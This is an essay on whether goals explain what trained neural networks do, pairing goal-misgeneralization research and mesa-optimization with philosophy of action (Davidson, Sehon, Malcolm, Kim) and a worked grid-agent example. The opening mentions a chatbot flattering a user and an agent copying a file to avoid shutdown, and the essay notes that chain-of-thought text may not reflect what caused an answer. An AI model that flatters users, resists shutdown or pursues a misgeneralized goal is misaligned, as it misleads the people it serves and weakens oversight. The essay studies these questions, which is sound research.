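# Do goals explain what trained neural networks do, or only redescribe it?

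## What is it to explain a network's output by a goal, and what by a mechanism?

People explain one another's behaviour by its purposes. They might say that a woman crossed the road to catch the bus. This is a goal explanation, which cites an outcome that the behaviour was for. Many goal explanations are also intentional explanations, which cite beliefs and desires as well. For example, she wanted to catch the bus and believed that it stopped on the other side. Engineers, journalists and users talk about artificial neural networks in the same way. They say that a chatbot flattered a user to please him, or that a software agent copied a file to avoid shutdown.

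Given a trained network and its input, arithmetic determines the output, or the odds of each output if the program draws at random. No term for a purpose appears in that arithmetic. Some people conclude that goals are only a convenient way to restate what the network does. Others hold that a goal can be a real cause of behaviour, in a network as in a person, and that an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "goal", "mechanism" and "explain" mean, and the two are easy to confuse.

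### Networks and training

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the network's input, while weights stay the same.

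Developers start with random weights and run a training program that adjusts them, over very many examples, to improve a chosen score called the training objective. In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, which the program gives when the system does something the developers have specified, such as reaching a particular place. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the network calculates its outputs without using the training objective.

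A language model is a network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a long answer consists of many outputs. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, and then usually train it further by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks approve.

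Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can read like a statement of purpose ("I need to get the tests to pass"). But it is output from the same weights, and it may or may not reflect what led to the answer.

A much smaller system raises the same problem. Suppose a network steers an agent around a five-by-five grid, one step at a time. Walls block some squares, and their layout changes between episodes. One square is marked, and the agent gets a reward for reaching it. In every training episode, the marked square is in the top right corner.

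### Three things people call "the goal"

The developer of the grid network wanted an agent that finds the marked square wherever it is. Training rewarded the agent for reaching the marked square, in layouts where that square was always in the corner. The trained network may pursue the square, the corner, some blend of the two, or nothing that could be called a goal. People use "the goal" to mean what the developer wanted, what training rewarded, or what the trained network pursues.

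*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) has separate terms for them: the intended goal of the programmers, the base objective that training optimises, and the mesa-objective, which a trained system works towards if it has itself become an optimiser. Training selects networks by their outputs on the training data, not by the objective, if any, that they use to compute those outputs. A network that heads for the corner and a network that heads for the mark earn the same reward in the training grids, so the reward cannot favour one over the other.

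In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the point without assuming that the network is an optimiser. Two settings of the weights can yield functions that both do well on the training data but differ on new data. Which setting a training run produces depends on the biases of the network's design and training method, and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a real counterpart to the grid. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to run through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse could still get through the mazes, but it ignored the cheese and ran to the corner. The paper calls the reward used in training the "intended objective" and the reward that the mouse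 appears to optimise the "behavioural objective". Two terms are enough here because the training reward matched what the researchers wanted. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, and then what they want and the training objective need separate names too.

Reward can have little influence on a system's behaviour after training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the new bot and accumulated negative reward, even though its inputs included the reward it had received so far.

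Shah and colleagues deliberately use a weak definition of having a goal, on which a trained system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the system needs no inner representation of any of them. This definition is useful for spotting failures, but it can't settle whether goals explain anything, because it requires only that the goal fit the behaviour. The stronger notion is the operative goal, which is the goal because of which a behaviour occurs, not just one that the behaviour happens to serve. During training, the mouse's runs served "get the cheese" and "get to the corner" equally well, but it doesn't follow that both goals were operative.

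The goal an agent pursues also doesn't have to be one of the simple candidates. Shah and colleagues trained another agent on short episodes in a grid with apples to eat, monsters to avoid and shields that protect against them. Monsters were nearly always around during those episodes, so collecting shields was useful. In longer test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though it did so less consistently than an agent that always prefers shields would have. The researchers place its goal somewhere in the middle of a spectrum.

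### Three things to explain

We can ask why the agent stepped left at a given moment, which is a question about one output. We can also ask why it ends up in the top right from almost any start and around almost any wall, which is a question about a pattern of outputs across situations. A third question is why a network with this machinery exists. A good answer to one of these questions is often a bad answer to another.

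Philosophers of science distinguish etiological explanations, which give the causal history of a thing, from constitutive explanations, which describe the mechanism that underlies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) credits this distinction to Wesley Salmon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates it with memory. An etiological explanation of how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives might cite brain development and the way parents interact with their children. Explaining how people encode such episodes requires a constitutive explanation, which describes the working parts involved.

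We explain why the grid network's machinery exists by describing its history, which consists of the reward, the training layouts and the random starting weights. We explain the pattern in its behavior by describing how the machinery works. Explaining a single step takes some of both the history and the mechanism, because a particular input arrived and a network built in this way turned it into "left".

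These explanations are easy to confuse. Someone who says "it stepped left because training rewarded it for reaching the square" is describing how the network got its weights. The trained network doesn't need a reward to calculate its output, and past rewards affect that output only through those weights.

Goal explanations look strongest when applied to a pattern of outputs. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model produced the question "What's 6?". That output looks like a glitch on its own, but the model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly and produced needless questions when there were none. The whole pattern fits the goal of querying the user at least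 once before answering, though it remains open whether that fit amounts to an explanation.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, changing the electrical state of the second cell. Explaining the signal means showing how each stage produces the next. Later definitions are looser. The one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as broadly accepted does not require regularity, only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon.

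An account of a mechanism must include at least some detail about internal causes, which rules out pure redescription. For example, saying that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue" only repeats that it causes hallucinations.

A mechanistic explanation needs some detail, but not all of it. A printout of every weight in a network would let someone recompute any output, but it would not show which parts matter for a given behaviour or how they work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists relevance among the norms of mechanistic explanation and rejects the idea that more detail always makes an explanation better. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and parameters often don't correspond to any meaningful role in what a network does. Researchers therefore look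 for larger or more spread-out parts.

Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how OpenAI researchers studied the units of an image-recognition network that respond to curves. They visualised the weights into each unit, grouped the units into families and traced the connections back to the input. In their account, early units that respond to simple oriented patterns feed units that respond to lines, and these feed the units that respond to curves. This account is mechanistic even though it leaves out nearly all of the individual weights.

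Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is one activity in a brain circuit, and it has its own mechanism in the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues conclude that no single level is uniquely the mechanistic one. Their levels are wholes and their parts, but cognitive scientists also use "levels" for different descriptions of the same system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, distinguishes the function that shapes a model, the solution the model seems to have found, and how its weights and units implement that solution. A goal looks more like a description at the first of these three levels than like a part of a system, which is one reason people disagree about whether it belongs in a mechanistic account.

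Mechanistic explanations routinely say what parts are for, so mechanism and purpose are not plain opposites. Machamer and colleagues treat the function of a part as the role it plays in a mechanism, as when the heart pumps blood and so delivers oxygen to the body. Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, is stricter and counts a system as a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function. Receptors in muscle are therefore mechanisms for contraction and never for paralysis, even when a disease of the receptors paralyses the patient. Garson contrasts this with Carl Craver's view that the function of a whole system depends on what researchers have chosen to study, so that there can be a mechanism for drug addiction.

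The two views also differ about the grid agent when it walks to the corner while the mark lies elsewhere. On Craver's view, a researcher can look for the mechanism for corner-seeking. On Garson's view, if the network's function is what its developer designed it to do, there is only a mechanism for reaching the marked square, and it has failed. Neither description shows that the network pursues anything. A heart valve is for keeping blood moving in one direction, but nobody thinks the valve has that as its goal.

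### One step left, described three ways

In one training episode, a wall runs along the fourth row from the bottom of the grid, with a single gap at the far left. The agent stands just below the wall, in the second column, and the mark is in the top right corner. The agent steps left.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the last layer before the output has only three units, with activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 on this input. Each possible move has its own three weights, one for each unit, and its score is the sum of each activation times its weight.

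| Move | Activations times weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.4) + 1.0 × 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Down | 2.0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 1.0 × 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Right | 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 1.0 × (−0.2) | 0.3 |
| Up | 2.0 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.1 | −0.8 |

The program takes the move with the highest score. The three activations come from similar sums in earlier layers, and so on back to the numbers that encode the walls, the agent and the mark.

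A goal explanation of the same step is that the agent went left in order to reach the marked square. The shortest route to that square takes seven steps and starts with a step left, towards the gap. A rival explanation is that the agent went left in order to reach the top right corner, which would involve the same route. No training episode could distinguish the two explanations, because the marked square is in the top right corner in all of them.

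If we now move the mark to the bottom right corner, on the agent's side of the wall, anyone who accepted "reach the square" will expect a step down or right, and anyone who accepted "reach the corner" will expect another step left. So the two goal sentences lead to different predictions. Redoing the arithmetic with the new input also gives a prediction, and a more reliable one.

If the agent does go left again, that is evidence against "reach the square" but doesn't refute it. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Perhaps this one is after the square and "believes" that the square is still at the top right. Other explanations may also fit. Langosco and colleagues had an agent that ran to the right-hand end of each level,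 past the coin it was supposed to collect, and they needed extra experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall at the end". Testing the agent in a few more layouts will rule out some explanations, and examining or changing the inside of the network may rule out more.

All this assumes that the candidates can be right or wrong. If "in order to reach the corner" means only that the agent tends to finish in the corner, it explains the tendency no better than a drug's hallucinogenic virtue explains the hallucinations. If it means that something about the corner, or about how the network registers the corner, made the agent go left, it is a claim about causes and could be false. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers of mechanism hope to fit goal and intentional explanations into a broadly causal picture, while others think that intentional explanations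 also place a state in a rational order, which a list of causes leaves out.

Someone with every weight and activation can already say why "left" got the highest score and work out what the network will do in any other layout. What more could they learn from the explanation "in order to reach the square", or "in order to reach the corner"?

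## Why must an explanation by purpose say something about causes?

Explanations by purpose seem to run backwards in time. If the grid agent steps left in order to reach the corner, then its arrival six moves later explains the step. But causes don't come after their effects, and some goals are never reached. If an episode runs out of time before the agent reaches the corner, the arrival never happens, so it can't have caused the step.

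The usual answer puts a present state in place of the future outcome. As Alston (1986) observes, some ways of wording these explanations suggest "final causality", in which a future goal explains the action. Other wordings do not, and the causal reading that dominated English-language philosophy when he wrote takes its lead from them. The woman who crossed the road to catch the bus did so because she already wanted to catch it. Her wanting came before her crossing, even if the bus then left without her. For the grid agent, the counterpart would be some activation that registers where the corner lies before the network works out its scores for the four moves. This removes the puzzle about time, but the explanation now depends on there being such a state, which is something we would have to check. (Some philosophers look to the past instead, and found purposes on the selection that shaped a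 system.)

A second complaint is that purposes are as empty as the powder's "hallucinogenic virtue", or as the "sleep-inducing power" that a would-be doctor in a play by Molière uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep. The philosopher Donald Davidson discusses a less absurd case in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). If someone puts a water-soluble lump in water, it follows from the meaning of "water-soluble" that the lump dissolves. Davidson thinks we still learn a little from being told that it's soluble, because something might dissolve on one occasion without being soluble. But we would learn far more from a fact about the lump's crystal structure that we could connect with dissolving only by experiment.

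Solubility explains so little because there is only one test for it. Desires are different, according to Davidson, because there is also evidence for them in feelings and in actions other than the ones they are meant to explain. If we attribute a goal to the grid agent only because it tends to end up in the corner, that goal is much more like solubility than like a desire. A better explanation needs further evidence of the goal, such as a state inside the network or the agent's behaviour in layouts that we didn't use to attribute the goal.

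Philosophers have also used the emptiness complaint to argue that reasons cannot be causes. The argument, as Sayre-McCord (1989) describes it in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, is that a person's reasons are conceptually connected to her actions, but according to a principle of Hume's, a cause is never conceptually connected to its effect.

Davidson replies that conceptual connections depend on how we describe events, while causal relations hold between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but something still caused the fire. He accepts that we redescribe an action when we give the reason for it, as when we say that a driver who raised his arm was signalling. But a redescription can include a cause. If we say that an injured man was burned, we redescribe his injury by its cause. So a goal explanation may both redescribe behaviour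 and give information about its causes.

### Having a reason and acting on it

When Davidson's essay appeared, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that a reason explains an action by showing what made it sensible in the agent's eyes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". These contemporaries did not think the sentence cited Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling.

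Davidson agrees that reasons do this. On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that the action is of that kind. Which reason explains an action also depends on how we describe it. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants the light on, and in doing so alerts a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action under two descriptions, but his reason explains it only under the first. The grid agent's step left is likewise a step towards the gap, towards the corner and away from the right-hand edge. A goal that explains the step under one of these descriptions may not explain it under the others.

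Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago. She could meet Carol there, and she could meet Steve. She goes, but only to meet Carol. She also wanted to see Steve and believed that the trip would let her do so. Seeing Steve makes the trip just as sensible as seeing Carol does, yet it is false that she went because she wanted to see Steve.

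So "because" must refer to some fact beyond the desire, the belief and the action. Davidson asks what turns "he exercised and he wanted to reduce and thought exercise would do it" into a statement of why the man exercised, and answers that the desire and the belief caused the exercising. People can be wrong about what caused even their own actions. Someone who poisons Charles both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way may be mistaken about which motive moved him.

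Davidson argues that a reason explains an action by causing it. Opponents such as A. I. Melden suggested instead that we explain an action by placing it in a wider pattern or context. For example, a driver approaches a turn, knows that he ought to signal and knows how to, and raises his arm. Davidson objects that all this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason. The pattern helps only if it already includes the fact that the driver acted *for* the reason, which is what we wanted to understand. Cause and effect, however, form a pattern that we already know to be explanatory. Davidson presents the causal account as the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative", so his argument depends on the weakness of the alternatives.

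Davidson argues that reasons can cause actions even though we have no strict laws connecting the two. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may use different terms from ours. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, we wouldn't expect to find a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the exact rule for the grid agent's moves is in its weights and contains no term for a corner. On Davidson's account, a state that registers the corner can still cause a step left.

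### Purposes without causes

Davidson's view, which philosophers call causalism, became the standard view. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, defines it as the thesis that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological (by purpose). Several critics of causalism think they can say what separates Carol from Steve without mentioning causes.

Carl Ginet's proposal is the simplest. As Capraru reports it, Amelie travels in order to meet Carol if, while travelling, she intends to meet Carol by doing so. This intention accompanies the trip but need not cause it. George Wilson's proposal is similar. In *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, Speaks (2004) presents Wilson's view that the relation "was for the purpose of satisfying" can replace causation between a desire and an action. Suppose someone wants to be in class on time and gets up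 early, but not for that reason. Davidson would say that her desire didn't cause her to get up. Wilson can say that she didn't intend *this particular* act of getting up to get her to class. Unlike her desire, which concerns acts of a general kind, an intention in acting concerns the very act she is performing, so it doesn't need a causal link to connect it to that act.

Speaks sees a real answer to Davidson here, though he has doubts. Davidson could accept everything Wilson says about acting "in order to" and then analyse that phrase causally. People also do some things for their own sake, and it is hard to say what further end these actions serve. Trained networks raise a further problem, because Ginet and Wilson both rely on the agent's intentions. Anyone who doubts that the grid agent has goals will also doubt that it has intentions about particular steps.

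Sehon (2005), in *Teleological Realism*, relies less on what accompanies the action. He argues that ordinary explanations of behaviour cite the state of affairs the agent directed it toward, and that this directing cannot be reduced to causation. On his view, we identify the goal by interpretation, looking for one that the behaviour suits well and that would be worth having from the agent's point of view. To decide between two candidates, we ask what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, quotes the test: would the agent still have acted if the action would achieve one goal but harm the other? For example, if Amelie would have stayed at home had the trip let her see Steve but kept her from seeing Carol, then she was not travelling to see Steve.

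On Sehon's account, a goal explains an action only if the agent would not have acted that way without the goal and would have acted differently if the goal had required it. Walden, in a review also titled *Teleological Realism*, illustrates this with Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta to find his father Odysseus. If the explanation is correct, he would not have gone to Sparta without that goal, other things being equal, and he would have gone to Troy if finding his father had required it. Sehon thinks this readiness to use other means distinguishes explanations by purpose from causal ones.

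Walden suspects that explaining an action by its goal is the same as explaining it by the agent's desire. We easily switch between "in order to find his father" and "because he wanted to find his father", and once we know what Telemachus wanted, there seems to be nothing left for the goal to explain. Walden also finds the condition about Troy odd, because we wanted to know why Telemachus went to Sparta, and hearing that he would have gone anywhere doesn't help. But if Telemachus would have gone to Sparta wherever his father was, we would doubt that he was looking for him. So the condition seems right, although a causalist can accept it too.

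A more serious difficulty is that people have backup reasons. Suppose Amelie is going to Chicago to see Carol, but would have gone to see Steve if Carol had been away. Sehon's test gives the wrong result, or none, because she would still have travelled if the trip had served only the goal of seeing Steve or only the goal of seeing Carol. Davidson notices the same structure in "Freedom to Act" (1973), where he allows that a man's own wants and beliefs may cause him to do something that other forces would have made him do anyway. What would have happened otherwise is therefore evidence, but not proof, of what moved someone.

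Alfred Mele, a causalist, challenges the non-causal side with a thought experiment. Norm is climbing a ladder to fetch his hat. Halfway up, Martians shut down the parts of his brain that he would use to try to move, and they move his limbs just as he had planned to move them. If he changed his plan, the Martians would give control back to him. His body still moves in a way that suits his goal, and it seems to him that he is directing it, but Mele thinks that Norm is no longer climbing. A causalist can say that Norm's intention has stopped producing the movements in the normal way. Wilson and Sehon, on the non-causal side, have to respond without appealing to what causes the movements.

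Sehon has replied to Mele, and his counterfactual test supports the answer that Norm's movements don't respond to his goals as an agent's should. They suit his goals only while the Martians choose to cooperate. If the Martians changed their minds, his body would do something that made no sense given those goals. But we could imagine Martians who are certain never to change their minds. Someone who relies on the test must then either accept that Norm is climbing after all or find something else that is missing, and the most natural candidate is the causal role of his own intention.

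Capraru thinks that Ginet and others have met Davidson's challenge, but poses a new one, which is to explain why people often do what they have reason to do. This is unsurprising if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but otherwise looks like a huge coincidence. Wilson treats it as a fundamental fact about agents that they would not try to do something without an objective, but this does not explain why their actions often match their reasons.

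Capraru's argument is weaker for networks than for people. If the grid agent reaches the corner from almost every start, that isn't a coincidence either, but the cause need not be a goal. Training could have built up many separate reflexes, one for each kind of layout, with no state anywhere that concerns the corner.

Sehon's account may not cover networks at all. According to Stoutland, Sehon excludes heat-seeking missiles, plants and wasps, because causal explanations can fully account for what they do and they are unlikely to have any system of values. He includes cats, because their behaviour is rich enough for us to make sense of things being good from a cat's perspective. The grid agent looks more like the missile. If so, talk of its goals is shorthand for causes even on Sehon's view, and we still have to ask which causes.

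### The right effect by the wrong route

Causalists also face a difficulty. In "Freedom to Act", Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he didn't loosen his hold intentionally, let alone in order to be rid of the weight.

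Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The chain can go wrong outside the agent, as in an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Requiring that events follow the agent's plan might rule out this case, but not that of the climber, whose chain goes wrong between his attitudes and his hands. Davidson concludes that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and he despairs of spelling out what the right way is. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sehon argues in a later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, that the proposed solutions fail.

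A network could have deviant chains too. Suppose the grid agent has a unit that registers the mark in the top right corner, and this unit's activation is sometimes so large that "left" gets the highest score wherever the walls are. In our layout, left happens to be the correct move. A signal about the mark has then caused a step that serves the goal of reaching the mark, but the agent didn't step left for the sake of that goal, just as the climber didn't let go for the sake of his.

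A causalist can borrow Sehon's condition about other means to help here. If the climber could have shed the weight only by pulling a lever, his nerves would not have made him pull it. If the gap in the wall had been on the right, the swamped network would still have gone left. In both cases the desire or signal causes a movement but doesn't adjust it to what the goal requires. The condition probably can't solve the whole problem, because Norm's movements were well adjusted to his goal and still weren't his. But it rules out the cases most likely to arise in a small network, and anyone can test for it by changing the layout.

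A middle view is that reason explanations presuppose causes without citing them. Someone who asks why Amelie went to Chicago assumes that something in her psychology led to the trip. The answer gives the purpose she saw in the trip, and only this rational connection explains why she went. On this view, reason explanations are not causal explanations, although they would fail if the presupposed causes were absent. This may well be right about conversations between people, who have good grounds for presupposing such causes. But people disagree about whether a state that concerns the goal led to a trained network's output, so an explanation that presupposes such a state assumes what is in dispute.

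### What a goal explanation has to supply

The arguments of these philosophers support three requirements, though no philosopher here lists them in quite this form. A goal explanation should distinguish the goal that produced the behaviour from goals that the behaviour merely served. It should specify what would have been different without that goal. And it should give us information that a description of the mechanism does not.

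The grid agent shows how demanding these requirements are. In the earlier layout, it stands just below a wall with a gap at the far left. We will assume we know what two of its three final units respond to. The first unit is active when the shortest route to the *marked square* starts with a step left. The third is active when the shortest route to the *top right corner* starts with a step left, wherever the mark is. Both are active here, and both raise the score for "left". We can set either activation to zero, leave the other units alone and recompute the four scores.

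| Units set to zero | Left | Down | Right | Up | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | Left |
| First (square) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Left |
| Third (corner) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 | Left |
| First and third | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Right |

The agent still steps left when we remove only the signal about the square or only the signal about the corner. It goes right only when we remove both. So the claim "it would not have gone left without the goal of reaching the square" is false, and so is the same claim about the corner. Either signal was enough, though the signal about the square added more to the score for "left" (1.8, against 0.7). Perhaps neither goal was *the* operative one. Davidson's argument does not guarantee a single operative goal, although Capraru's example of Amelie makes it natural to expect one.

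If the third unit's weights had been zero for every move, the network would have registered the way to the corner but not used it. The step would still have served the goal of reaching the corner, just as Amelie's trip served the goal of seeing Steve, but the goal would have played no part in causing the step.

Behaviour alone can mislead us about this network. Suppose we move the mark to the bottom right corner, so that the first unit switches off and the other two stay as they were. The agent still steps left, by 0.5 to 0.2. An observer who applied Sehon's test would conclude that it had been heading for the corner all along, although in the original layout the signal about the square contributed more to the step left. The test correctly shows what the agent does when the two goals conflict, but not what caused its step when they agreed.

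So far we have compared only two signals, and a signal that raises the score for "left" in one layout might be only a reflex. To count as part of a goal, it should belong to a mechanism that produces suitable steps when the circumstances change. The gap in the wall can be in any of five columns, and the agent can start just below the wall in any of five, which makes 25 situations. If the agent is trying to reach the top right corner by the shortest route, it will step towards the gap in all 25, or up if it is already under the gap. That one sentence covers every case, while someone with only the weights would get the same moves from 25 separate calculations.

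But a list of weights is a weak alternative to the goal explanation. A stronger one might be that some units register the column of the gap, others register the column of the agent, and the difference between them raises the score for "left" or "right". This mechanistic explanation also covers all 25 cases, and it explains how the agent handles them. The goal explanation has an advantage only if it applies more widely. If the agent uses different circuits to get to the corner around walls of quite different shapes, then "it is heading for the corner" adds something that a description of any one circuit leaves out. If a single circuit does everything, the goal may be just a short name for what that circuit does.

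Even in the more favourable case, we might have gained only a better description, not another cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* describes Jack waking Jill by coming into the room. "Jack's walking in the room" and "Jack's stomping in the room" can refer to the same event, but only the second explains why she woke up. Likewise, "heading for the corner" might be an informative description of activations that would have produced the step however we described them. Norman Malcolm and Jaegwon Kim have argued, in different ways, that a purpose has no separate causal role when the mechanism is complete.

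## If the weights and the input fix the output, what is left for a goal to cause?

Malcolm (1968) argues in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* that a complete physical account of human movement would leave people's intentions with nothing to cause. He imagines a neurological theory that explains and predicts every movement of the body except those that outside forces produce. The theory would treat the body as a causal system as complete as a petrol engine. It would explain the movements of someone who signals a taxi or plays chess without mentioning what that person wanted.

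No such theory existed in 1968, and none exists for people today. For a trained network, however, the complete account is a computation that anyone with the weights can rerun. They can also stop it halfway to read the activations, or change one of them and see what happens. (If the program picks outputs at random, they can fix the random draws too.) So if Malcolm's argument is sound, it already applies to networks. *Malcolm's Argument*, a page for a philosophy course, applies the argument to machines and concludes that they can't act autonomously, because the equivalent of a neurological explanation is possible for everything they do.

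### The man on the ladder

Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. He states the two kinds of explanation in parallel forms.

| | Neurological | Purposive |
|---|---|---|
| General premise | Any organism with structure S that is in neural state q makes movement m. | Any organism that has goal G, and thinks it must do B to bring G about, does B. |
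| Particular premise | This organism has structure S and was in state q. | This organism had goal G and thought it must do B. |
| Conclusion | It made movement m. | It did B. |

Both general premises need the proviso that there are no countervailing factors, such as a broken arm or a missing ladder. Even with the proviso, the neurological premise is a law that an experiment could refute, because nothing in the description of a neural state connects it by meaning with a movement. Malcolm thinks the purposive premise is true because of what "want" means, so no experiment could refute it. If the man has a ladder, no fear of heights and nothing else holding him back, yet stays on the ground, Malcolm says he doesn't really want his hat back. The purposive premise can still be hard to apply. When a lazy youth says he wants to be a trapeze artist but often skips his exercises, Malcolm allows that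 there may be no right answer about whether he has that goal.

Malcolm concludes that neurological laws can't be more basic than the purposive principle, because the principle is true by its meaning and so doesn't depend on laws that might have been different. On his view, a discovery about the brain could at most show that the principle never applies to anyone, not that it is false.

Malcolm argues that a complete neurological theory would leave nothing for a goal to cause. If the man's neural states were enough to produce his movements, he would have gone up the ladder in the same way "regardless of his desire or intention". But if wanting the hat had caused the climb, he wouldn't have climbed without wanting it. Since the theory covers every movement, no intention would ever cause one. Malcolm thinks the concept of an intention includes effects on behaviour, so he infers that nobody would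 have any intentions. Nobody could consistently assert the theory either, since asserting is an intentional act. Malcolm doesn't take this to prove the theory false, and in a postscript he admits he isn't entirely convinced that complete neurological and intentional explanations exclude each other.

The point about meaning shows less than it seems to. It may follow from the meaning of "want" that anyone who wants his hat will climb if nothing holds him back. But whether this particular man wants his hat doesn't follow from the meaning of the word, and could well depend on the state of his brain. Similarly, it might follow from the meaning of "trying" that an agent trying to reach the square will step towards it unless something interferes, but whether the grid agent is trying to reach the square depends on its weights.

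So Malcolm's argument depends on the step from "his neural states were enough" to "he would have climbed regardless". He supports this step with the case of a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. Turning the knob had no effect on the door, so the man didn't open it. But the mechanism would have opened the door even if the man had kept his hands in his pockets. A neural state excludes an intention in this way only if the state could have been there without the intention.

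### Enough, but not regardless

Alvin Goldman made this kind of objection in "The Compatibility of Mechanism and Purpose" (1969). He accepts that a desire can cause behaviour only if the behaviour would not have happened without it, except where two separate causes would each have been enough. But he denies that a desire becomes unnecessary once a neural state is sufficient for the behaviour. Jaegwon Kim, in his essay on the debate, *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), writes that Goldman described a type of situation in which the same behaviour has both a physiological and a rational explanation.

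Suppose the man is in neural state q when, and only when, he wants his hat back. State q is enough to send him up the ladder. But if he hadn't wanted his hat, he wouldn't have been in state q, and he would have stayed on the ground unless something else had sent him up. So even though state q is enough to make him climb, his climbing can still depend on his wanting the hat.

The same is true of the grid agent. The arithmetic was enough to determine its step left, but that step still depended on the signals about the square and the corner, since the agent went right when we removed both.

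Malcolm anticipated a related reply, that the man's intention is identical to a neural state. He thought this made no sense, because we would have to find out whether an intention is located in the brain. Goldman's point needs only a dependable link between the desire and the neural state, not an identity. But such a link isn't enough to make the desire a cause. A warning lamp might be lit when, and only when, a motor is running, but it doesn't turn the wheels, which would keep turning if we unscrewed the bulb. If the desire is a by-product of state q, as the light is of the motor, Malcolm's conclusion that desires cause nothing is still true, although his argument for it fails.

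### Kim's principle

Goldman's reply leaves two supposed causes of one climb, and we still want to know how they are related. Kim (1989) defends the principle that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation". The summary of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), applies this principle to Malcolm's question. The same behaviour can have a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, but at least one of them must depend on the other or be incomplete.

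McIntyre (2002) points out in *Supervenience and Explanatory Exclusion* that Kim gives no general definitions of "complete" and "independent" and relies on cases to make them clear. Some everyday cases help. If two bullets, each fatal, hit a man at the same moment, his death has two complete and independent causes. Such coincidences can happen, but it would be absurd to suppose that every human action is one. If a gas leak and a spark together cause an explosion, neither is the complete cause. If one explanation reduces to the other, then in Kim's words "in truth there is only one explanation here".

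The arithmetic is the complete cause of the grid agent's step, so a goal explanation can't supply a missing part. And no one thinks a goal outside the network is a second, separate cause of the agent's move left. So if the goal explanation is correct, it depends on the arithmetic. This conclusion is much milder than Malcolm's, because it allows a network to have goals that explain what it does.

*Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (Moore, 2016) traces how Kim's view later changed. Kim had once held that a pain can cause fear because the pain supervenes on a brain state that causes the fear. (One thing supervenes on another if it can't change without a change in the other.) By 2005, he thought that calling the pain a cause in this derivative sense was "only a gimmick with no meaning", since the brain state was sufficient by itself.

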